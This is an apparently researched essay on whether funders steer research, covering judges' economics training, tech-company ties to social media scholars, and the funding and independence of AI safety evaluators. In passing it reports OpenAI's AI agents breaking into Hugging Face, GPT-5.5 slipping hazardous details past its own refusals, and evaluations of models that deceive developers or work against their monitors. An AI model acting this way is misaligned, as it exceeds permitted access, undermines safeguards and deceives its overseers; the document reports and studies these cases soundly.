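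In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), Ash, Chen and Naidu compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. Judges who liked economics or had conservative views may have been keener to attend, but a judge's permanent views cancel out in this comparison. They also compared each judge with colleagues on the same court in the same year who attended at other times. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges' decisions had been following different trends. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so the colleagues being compared were deciding similar cases.

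Judges may still have attended just when their views were changing, but the course's admission rules reduced this problem. The organisers invited all federal judges and accepted them in the order they applied. For about the first ten years, applicants usually outnumbered places and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

| Outcome | Change in the years after the course | Standard error |
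|---|---|---|
| Use of economics language in opinions | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 percentage points | 7 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases (small sample) | 30 points | 13 |
| Conservative votes in other cases | 6 points | 7 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | 6 points | 3 |

These effects are large for a two-week course. The change in language eventually faded, but the change in votes against the agencies lasted. The effect on prison sentences was clearest for non-drug crimes. Ash and colleagues suggest that this reflects the teaching of instructors like Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs.

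The course's founder, Henry Manne, had raised $10,000 from each of eleven major corporations by stressing antitrust law. The estimates for antitrust cases mostly point in the companies' favour but are too imprecise to show whether the course helped them.

Unlike the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment, some judges readily said they had been influenced. Robert Carter, who identified as a social progressive and thought the lecturers had "Neanderthal views", credited the course with teaching judges like him to weigh the costs of a social good against its benefits. This influence was not necessarily a bias, since the lecturers taught mainstream economics and judges may have decided some cases better for knowing it. But the organisers chose what to teach and who taught it. One regular instructor recalled that liberal economists had to lecture on topics far from their own specialities. Selecting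 the teachers was enough to change the judges' decisions, even if every teacher was sincere.

Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that judges attended the course when their views were already changing. In most versions of their analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already changing during the three years before the course. In several alternative versions, this trend disappeared but the effect of the course remained. The results for language and for the agencies also depend on giving each year of a judge's work equal weight, however many cases the judge decided that year. *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (Cao, 2020) used the same design on regulatory cases in the lower federal courts and found no significant effect, but it probably had too little data to detect one.

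A stricter test would compare judges who got a place with judges who applied for the same session and had to wait. Both groups would have decided at the same time to attend, so a recent change in their views couldn't explain a difference between them. This test would require a record of who applied and when, but the lists Ash and colleagues obtained show only who attended.

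## What do the records show about technology companies and the academics they fund?

Technology companies support academics with money, data and joint projects, and no public register lists all of this support. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) traced this support through public records. They collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, written by 1,210 people. They looked for years in which each author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. Their data came from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and from the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked every job and grant by hand against another source.

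An article had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The article didn't have to be about the company.

| What the team found | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
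| A link to a company visible anywhere in the article | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, visible or not | 49% |

Of the 227 articles whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The 49% depends a lot on counting a paper when only one author has a tie. Only 21% of authors had one, but if ties were distributed at random, a paper with three authors would have about a 51% chance of including at least one author with a tie. Many of the ties are also weaker than a grant. Collaboration was the most common kind, so a scientist who once wrote a paper with a Google employee can count the same as one whose laboratory Meta funds.

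Public records miss most funding. When the team compared them with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The team can't release its data without identifying people, so outsiders can't easily check the counts. Its members also disclose their own links to technology companies. Google and Meta paid for some of them to stay at conferences, and Microsoft has funded a research centre to which two of them belong.

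Ties were also common among editors and reviewers. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles, and 34% of these editors had a tie. Editors with a recent tie handled 35% of the articles, and none of those articles disclosed the tie. About 11% of the papers these editors handled came from their own recent co-authors, though that is only about six papers. Of 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had a recent tie. The team estimates that 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere among the authors, editors and reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers are similar to named ones. But reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical, and the study didn't test whether editors with ties accepted different papers than editors without ties.

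### Who gets the support

The team measured each author's support in company-years, so three years of funding from or collaboration with each of two companies counts as six. The average was 1.27 and the maximum was 33. The top tenth of authors held 79% of the total, or an average of about ten company-years each, compared with 0.3 for everyone else. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything), was 0.919.

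These two figures are slightly inconsistent, because if the top tenth held 79%, the Gini coefficient could be at most about 0.916. Either figure means support is very unequal, but much of the inequality comes from the authors who have none. If the 21% with ties had all received equal support, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.79 and the top tenth would hold 48%. Company-years also measure how long support lasted, not the amount of money.

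Either selection or scarce data would produce this kind of concentration. A company that wants favourable research can find a few academics whose work it likes and keep working with them. When data is scarce, access can depend on who already knows the company. The Carnegie Endowment's *Collaborative Models for Understanding Influence Operations* (2020) points out that researchers' collaborations with platforms typically rest on personal relationships, which don't scale. For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two academics could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. An academic who gets access once is therefore more likely to get it again, whatever their opinions.

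Authors with three or more articles in the sample probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a high profile attracts companies or companies help to create it. A third possibility is that productive people have more chances to acquire a tie. If each paper brought a 25% chance of working with a company employee, 58% of authors would have a tie after three papers and 82% after six, even if companies had no preference for anyone.

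Concentration doesn't count against steering either. Someone who has worked with a company for ten years has had more time to absorb its outlook and has more to lose if the relationship ends. The team's records include the year of each tie, so the team could compare what authors studied before and after their first tie, as Bertrand and colleagues did with nonprofits, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

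The study did find that articles with industry ties get about twice as much attention as those without, in citations, news stories and policy documents. It didn't establish why. Industrial selection requires the researchers a company favours to become more influential. The finding is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that companies have better data.

### Changing the question or changing the answer

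The team also sorted the articles into five groups by the earlier works they cited. Company ties were about as common as expected in the groups on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. They were unusually common in the group on misinformation sharing, which includes many experiments on why people share false headlines. They were rare in the group on platform dynamics. Ties were therefore more common in research on users than in research more likely to find fault with the platforms.

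Steering can change which questions researchers ask or which answers they reach. Suppose that $w_q$ is the share of studies that ask question $q$, and $r_q$ is the share of those studies whose results favour the companies. Then

$$\text{favourable share of the field} = \sum_q w_q\, r_q.$$

If 80% of studies of users' mistakes and 30% of studies of ranking algorithms produce results that favour the platforms, and there are equal numbers of each, 55% of all results will favour the platforms. If company money leads to four studies of users' mistakes for every study of algorithms, the figure rises to 70%, even though nobody has reached a different answer to any question.

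When funders steer conclusions, $r_q$ rises. Oostrom looked for this kind of change by comparing the same pairs of drugs, which held the question constant. The social media study measured only the $w_q$, so it doesn't show whether articles with ties reach conclusions that favour the companies, or how the $w_q$ became uneven. Meta might have supported people who were already studying false headlines, or people might have taken up the subject because money was available for it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

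Access to data could also affect which topics researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write in a 2025 article that platforms have given outsiders some data about what users do but very little about how their algorithms work or what users see. This pushes even independent researchers towards studying users. Researchers who studied how posts spread through networks may have had few ties to the companies because they could use data that platforms shared quite freely until the late 2010s.

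Other industries show a similar tilt. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes how Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of companies' influence on research agendas. Nineteen compared topics by funder and found that companies favour subjects they can make money from. Food companies, for example, tend to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to their products, rather than on whole diets. Seven studies used internal documents, which showed that companies had deliberately tried to reshape whole fields.

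Comparing topics by funder can't show whether funders select researchers or steer them, for the same reason that the agreement gap can't. The remaining ten studies come closer because they asked researchers about their own experience. Fabbri reports that industry funding was associated with a tendency to shift towards more applied, commercial research. However, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that researchers may not notice what influences them, and earlier findings conflict on whether corporate ties skew academic agendas at all. In Fabbri's review, researchers' opinions about industry's role also tended to match whether they accepted its money.

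At the National Academies workshop, Bero gave an extreme example of a funder avoiding a question. A 1996 analysis examined projects funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research, the tobacco industry body that later supported Enstrom. None of the peer-reviewed projects focused on passive smoking. They covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air. The projects on passive smoking were not peer-reviewed, and they appeared in court cases.

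A technology company can influence what academics propose to study before it pays them. AlgorithmWatch's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics* explains that Facebook invited academics to submit proposals and decided alone which to fund, so applicants had to guess what it wouldn't accept. There is no record of the proposals that academics decided not to write. Facebook also gave $7.5 million to an AI ethics institute in Munich and said that no strings were attached. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that the contract let Facebook stop the money from one year to the next if it disliked the institute's staff. This put pressure on the institute to please Facebook in order to keep its funding, though the institute may never have changed its work because of it.

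There is less evidence on whether funding changes what researchers conclude. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in two studies. Researchers inside Meta who studied the benefits of Facebook for well-being accepted results with $p < 0.1$. When Meta and outside academics later studied people who left Facebook before the 2020 election, they found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump with $p = 0.015$, but treated it as not significant because correcting for testing many outcomes raised $p$ to 0.076. That result would have met the first study's standard. But such corrections are good practice, the two studies had different authors, and critics of Meta chose the examples.

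### Company money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made an early attempt to count ties between technology companies and AI researchers. They checked the websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose websites gave enough information, they found that 58% had received such funding.

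| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of those known | Possible range for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The true figures are probably lower than those for the known cases, because one award listed on a website is enough to show that someone was funded, while ruling out funding requires a fairly complete CV. If jobs, internships and support during a doctorate also count, the share for AI ethics rises to 32 of the 33 known cases, but another 16 cases are unknown.

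Abdalla and Abdalla argue that companies decide what gets researched by acting as a kind of grant agency, and that professors will feel pressure to adapt their work, but they didn't compare anyone's work before and after a grant. Their data show no sign that companies singled out ethicists, since AI professors in general were just as likely to have funding. They also cite reporting about academics who received industry money after taking positions the industry liked, and who then published more papers with similar positions. In those cases, the industry funded people who already agreed with it, and the money may only have increased how much they published.

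Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, covered far more papers but used a narrower definition of a tie. They examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and counted a paper as industry-funded only if it acknowledged money from a company, though not necessarily a Big Tech company. The industry-funded share rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 49% in the social media study, which also counted past links, unpaid collaboration and ties that the authors hadn't mentioned.

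Between 2018 and 2022, the median industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups. Comparing these percentages is misleading because each is a group's h-index (the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each) divided by the number of papers in the group. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so smaller groups look better, and the industry-funded group is the smallest.

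The study's claim that industry-funded research is more insular is also doubtful. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but by only two percentage points, and this preference for their own group was even stronger among papers with public or nonprofit funding and among unfunded papers. The evidence that industry-funded papers cite a narrower range of subjects is a little better. They made 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% for unfunded ones. These figures don't show whether company-funded papers reached conclusions that suited the companies.

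### When only the company has the data

Some research is impossible without a company's cooperation. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry-Academic Partnerships*, argue that companies hold data that is very valuable to social science, but that scholars often can't get it because of privacy, trade secrets and politics. They proposed a new kind of partnership, and Facebook joined the first one, Social Science One.

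University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes the newest paper from the 2020 election project. For three months, Meta removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. The researchers tracked ten outcomes on each of Facebook and Instagram, including belief in false claims and political polarisation, and found no measurable change. Nobody could have run this experiment without Meta. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, but the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

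Meta could still affect the result. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice. From around early November 2020, Meta took 63 emergency measures to reduce falsehoods for all users. These measures cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by an estimated 24%, according to one analysis of a related study. If the comparison group's feeds already had less of this content than usual, the experiment was less likely to find an effect. This could happen even if Meta had chosen the academics at random and never tried to influence them.

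Nobody appears to have published a scholarly reply to the 2026 study of ties, but a dispute in *PNAS* concerns some of the same issues. In 2025, Nicole Krause, Isabelle Freiling and Dietram Scheufele criticised academics' work with Meta. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agreed that companies have too much power over data but strongly rejected the claim that their project had let Meta control how they coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objected that relying on a platform's own classifications makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The ADM+S Centre reports that Meta has said it made its changes clear to the researchers at the time. If both statements are true, the academics knew about the changes but readers of the papers didn't.

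Drug companies test their own products, so medicine routinely accepts the kind of conflict of interest that Freiling told the University of Utah nobody would accept in research on drugs or tobacco. But the FDA can see the results of trials that companies never publish, and social media has no equivalent. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, researchers in Social Science One waited almost two years for Facebook's data and had already produced several papers when it emerged that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from the dataset. There is no sign that this was deliberate, but outsiders had no other data to check against.

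A company can also limit what researchers study through the data it provides. In a more recent project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes research transparency, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users. The laboratories are not allowed to ask what content those teenagers saw, so they can't examine one of the more likely sources of harm. Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

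Bak-Coleman and colleagues want to keep some collaboration between universities and companies, because it can give academics data they wouldn't otherwise have and help companies put research into practice. Abdalla and Abdalla favour ending or severely limiting the financial relationship. But that wouldn't have changed much in the election project, where the lead academics took no money and Meta controlled the data.

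## What is known about AI safety research paid for by AI developers?

Outside researchers who test the most capable AI models need the developers' cooperation, much as the election researchers needed Meta's. Many also depend on money from the developers or their employees, or from foundations linked to the developers. Funders and evaluators publish many of the terms of this support, but it is much harder to find out how the support affects the research.

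### Where the money comes from

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 and is worth a little over $10 million. The money came from the companies that founded the Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund at first. Such an administrator can act as an intermediary fund, which takes companies' money and decides independently who receives it. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the fund since then. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects.

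The OpenAI Foundation has much more to spend. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million of its grants for scientific datasets. Those grants aren't for safety research, but one of the foundation's three initial priorities is "AI Resilience", which includes technical work on reducing AI's risks. The foundation also gave SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, $17.2 million to expand a system for detecting outbreaks. The foundation's endowment is a stake in OpenAI of about 25%, and the two have almost identical boards.

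Developers' own grant calls tend to be smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000, up to $2 million in total, for research on AI safety and well-being. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. It said that the teams would control their conclusions and that negative results would be published too, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) quotes no contract.

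The largest corporate contribution to a single project is in credits and access to models rather than cash. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the two companies are contributing up to £200 million in this form to a biosecurity laboratory, alongside £100 million from the British government. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and researchers can spend them only on that company's products.

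Developers also pay for tests of their models. SecureBio has a separate AI division that runs them, and OpenAI covered its costs for evaluating GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio asks for funding in some cases and refuses it in others, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavourable findings.

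Gifts from developers' employees can be a large part of an evaluator's budget. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. These figures count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they exclude any gifts from investors and former employees.

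Other money comes through philanthropies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. It has also funded Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) puts the Redwood grant at $36 million and argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to safety research.

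| Route | Who chooses the recipients | What the payer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | The companies' association | Topics, further grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, under nearly the same board as OpenAI | Further grants |
| Developers' grant calls | The developer | Topics, credits, access to usage data |
| Paid evaluations | The developer | Access to the model, confidential details, repeat work |
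| Gifts from employees | Each donor | Further gifts |
| Philanthropies | The philanthropy | Topics, further grants |

### Influence without payment

A developer can have power over an evaluator without paying it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

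Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these agreements. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This limit on publication is a kind of result filtering written into the contract. It needn't favour OpenAI, since it applies to good and bad results alike, but the public can't check whether it does.

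Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreement lets OpenAI ask for redactions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits an essential part of the deal.

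Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

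The prospect of future access can put pressure on evaluators even when no fee is involved. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. If OpenAI disliked the first report, it could offer less access for the next. There is no sign that OpenAI has threatened this, and the evaluators can appeal to its executives and the board committee, but Transluce's staff can see the risk without being threatened.

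### Who gets chosen, and for what

Developers choose most of the organisations that check their safety claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says these claims rest "entirely" on the companies' own tests or on vendors they selected. This is a little too strong, since OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 also included tests by CAISI, a US government centre. Companies that choose their evaluators could pick lenient ones, but that doesn't show that they do. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke its promise on access, still considers all four of its assessors good choices.

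Grant calls that name preferred topics are clearer evidence of selection, but only of selection by topic. Thinking Machines Lab limited its grants to work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company releases such models itself. It listed directions it found promising, such as safeguards that survive later modification, and said it would also consider other projects. Some of the listed directions could produce unwelcome findings, such as how much harm a released model could do once somebody removes its safeguards. The company also wrote that negative results on lasting safeguards would be useful.

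Like company support for social media research, a call of this kind can change which questions people study without changing their answers. It also doesn't show whether applicants were already working on the topic or took it up for the credits. Philanthropies name topics too. Open Philanthropy called for work on capability evaluations because it thought these tests weren't on track to play the role that governments and companies expected.

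Developers' in-house research gives some idea of what they would fund if they followed their own interests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes products more useful, and 19 were about understanding the inner workings of models. Only one used deliberately misaligned models to study how deception arises, and none dealt with the risks of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to do more research on either topic.

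They also found no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developers. By 2026 OpenAI was having METR test its monitoring for this problem, so companies' priorities can change quickly. These papers came from the companies' own staff and don't include unpublished work, so they can't show which outsiders get grants.

Grant size can also affect what researchers find. Matias and Epps call OpenAI's December 2025 offer "grantwashing", meaning a gesture that funds research too small to settle anything while the company keeps the data that would help most. They compare its maximum of $100,000 with a median research grant of $642,918 from the US National Institute of Mental Health. If the number of participants is proportional to the budget, a study with the smaller grant has a standard error about 2.5 times as large. It would then have only about a 20% chance of detecting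 a harm that the larger study had an 80% chance of detecting.

The real difference may be smaller, because a large grant often pays for several studies. Matias and Epps also wrote before any of the funded research could have appeared, so their claim is a prediction. But if they are right, a company could get mostly inconclusive results from researchers it had neither picked for their views nor influenced in any other way.

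### People who already knew each other

Many of the people who fund, build and evaluate frontier models come from the same community. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, made AI risk one of its main causes before most of today's AI fortunes existed. Some of its members joined AI companies, some started evaluation groups, and some now fund those groups. Delaney and colleagues point out that worries about large-scale risk were an important motive for founding all three companies they studied.

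AI developers, funders and safety groups have some people in common. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the philanthropy Longview, and now heads Guidelight, which sets AI safety standards. Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, sits on its board, and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

This history supports the view that much of the agreement between funders and researchers comes from shared evidence. Suppose an Anthropic employee and a researcher at Transluce read the same arguments years ago and both concluded that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If the employee now donates to Transluce, the money didn't cause their agreement. The donation is still selection if the employee chose Transluce for its views, because a researcher who thinks the risk is exaggerated will probably get nothing.

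Such selection wouldn't necessarily favour the companies. A community that worries about catastrophe would probably fund people who look hard for dangerous behaviour in models. But it might neglect other harms, or be slow to consider that nobody should build these systems at all, partly because people who hold that view are unlikely to work for a developer and become wealthy donors. Shared history also makes it harder to tell whether funders later influence researchers, because if they have always agreed, there is no change of position to find.

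### SecureBio and GPT-5.5

The best-documented test of steering in this field is an evaluation that SecureBio published while waiting to hear about a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. A SecureBio employee who worked on outbreak detection first met a member of OpenAI's policy staff in May 2025. The OpenAI staff member later moved to the foundation, as did Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, and the talks continued there. By April 2026, when SecureBio's AI division tested GPT-5.5, the foundation had given very positive signals about a grant but no answer. The division's leaders knew about the application.

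The resulting report was unflattering. GPT-5.5 scored higher on a virology test than every human specialist who had taken it. SecureBio also found that the model sometimes declined a dangerous request but then provided part of the answer under the heading of a safer alternative. SecureBio published the report while the foundation was still deciding on the grant, and the foundation later awarded it the $17.2 million. The grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation formal control over what SecureBio says about models.

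How much this tells us depends on what kind of steering we have in mind. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the pending grant influenced the division ($S$) and that it did not ($N$). Once the division has published serious concerns ($R$), the probability of influence is

$$P(S \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R \mid S) + P(R \mid N)}.$$

Suppose the report had a 90% chance of being published without any influence. If influence would have cut this to 10%, because the division would almost always have kept quiet, then publication lowers the probability of influence from 50% to 10%. But if influence would only have softened some of the wording, leaving an 80% chance of publication, the probability falls only to 47%. Publication is therefore good evidence against crude suppression in this case, but almost no evidence about milder pressure.

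Even the first of these conclusions needs some caution. The employee who gave this account had helped win the grant and was explaining why readers should still trust SecureBio. If the division had held something back, the employee might have chosen a different evaluation as the example, or might not have known. Anyone can check that the concerns appeared in the public report, but the employee is the only source for the state of the negotiations in April.

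SecureBio also had protections that many grantees lack, because the grant was for a separate division with its own leadership, budget and goals. The employee considers the ordinary payment for the evaluation a closer tie in that respect, because it goes to the evaluators.

The report shows why mild steering would be hard to detect. The finding about refusals that still contained answers is in the body but not in the opening summary, where SecureBio called the refusals it saw in conversations with the model "relatively robust". This omission could be read as softening, but the summary also warned that differently worded prompts could weaken the refusals and that the model might help experts plan something harmful. The experts who spent about 22 hours questioning the model also did find that it usually steered away from dangerous details. To know whether the grant made any difference, we would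 need to know what summary the same people would have written without it.

The employee worries about this kind of gradual drift, in which evaluators become a little more generous without anyone asking them to. Donations from Anthropic's staff raise the same concern, since SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too. The employee also asked readers to watch for unfairly harsh reports, in case evaluators try too hard to prove their independence. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, also records that the model occasionally gave out potentially hazardous information when some safeguards were off. That doesn't look like drift, but two reports on different models are too few to show a trend.

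The employee's greatest concern about the grant was political cover rather than drift. OpenAI could point to the foundation's generosity and face less pressure to take costlier precautions, even if every SecureBio report were fair.

### Are the evaluators independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, tried to define independence in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked that evaluators not belong to AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted protection from retaliation and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The conditions rule out some ways companies could steer evaluators, but they allow fixed fees and gifts from the companies' employees.

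Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the 2026 study of social media researchers' industry ties, thinks the Forum's members can't meet their own standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

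The argument is mainly about whether the public can reasonably trust these groups. Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and some former employees have sold theirs, but Bak-Coleman expects these replies and considers them irrelevant because the structure stays the same. I think the map shows that the evaluators are less separate from the industry than the word "independent" suggests. It records who is connected to whom, not what they found, so it can't show that these connections changed any evaluator's conclusions.

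People involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Evaluators who follow it must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, answered that the standard has large gaps. It covers staff who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not staff who left the developer last month or have a job offer from it. Journals such as *PNAS* also ask about past ties.

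Bak-Coleman gives examples of these gaps in practice. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job. Goodfire, one of the groups now assessing OpenAI, took an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That investment might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI. Transluce's funding could have the same effect, since 32% of it comes from Anthropic employees.

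METR's November 2026 assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosures, so readers could find out about the talks. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern that companies were getting close to AI that builds its own successors, and led to calls for new regulation.

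This could mean that the prospect of a job had no effect, or that the finding wasn't unfavourable to Anthropic, which was about to offer shares to investors who might like the idea of faster research. It's clear which result a company wants from a drug trial, but often unclear in AI safety research, because evidence that a model is dangerous can also show how capable it is.

### Why a list of critics doesn't settle it

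Another reply to worries about funding is that grantees often criticise AI companies. Before Bak-Coleman's posts, an Open Philanthropy employee answered doubts about this by sharing about 30 links to criticism of frontier developers by the funder's staff and grantees. The links included social media posts, a safety scorecard that some grantees had helped to grade, and an open letter defending employees' right to warn the public about AI risks.

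The list disproves the claim that taking this money makes criticism impossible. It can't show how common criticism is, because that also depends on the total number of grantees. Sixteen grantees on such a list would be 16% of 100 grantees but 4% of 400. The staff member called it a convenience sample, and it has some of the expected weaknesses. Six of the links lead to posts by the same researcher, and after a reader asked, it emerged that two of the writers had no funding from Open Philanthropy.

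Even a correct rate wouldn't measure steering, because we would still need to know how many grantees would have criticised developers in public without the grant. If 16% did so with the grant, the figure might have been 30% without it, or Open Philanthropy might prefer people who are already critical. The list also leaves out anything grantees decided not to post. And Open Philanthropy isn't a developer, so its grantees' willingness to attack OpenAI is weak evidence about researchers who hope for OpenAI's money.

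Bak-Coleman's examples have a similar problem, since they come from someone looking for conflicts and don't show how many evaluations had none. Neither side has taken a complete set of evaluations, recorded the funding of each, and compared the findings.

No published study appears to have estimated either steering or the agreement gap in AI safety research. It would be a mistake to use estimates from medicine or the courtroom instead. Drug companies often run their own trials, and expert witnesses know which conclusion each side wants, whereas many AI evaluators joined the field because they feared what the developers were building.

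## How could a grant programme measure its own influence?

Outsiders have to look for a funder's influence in published papers and disclosures. The funder has better records, because it knows who applied, how reviewers rated them and whom it turned down. With some planning, a company or philanthropy that pays for AI safety research could estimate how much of its agreement gap comes from choosing people and how much from paying them. It could make at least four comparisons:

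| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Winners and losers of a lottery among good proposals | The effect of getting the grant, for everyone in the lottery |
| Applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off | The effect of getting the grant, for borderline applicants |
| Reports on the same model by evaluators with different payers | The effect of the payer, plus any difference between the evaluators |
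| One evaluator's reports on developers that pay it and developers that don't | The effect of payment, plus any difference between the developers' models |

### Drawing lots

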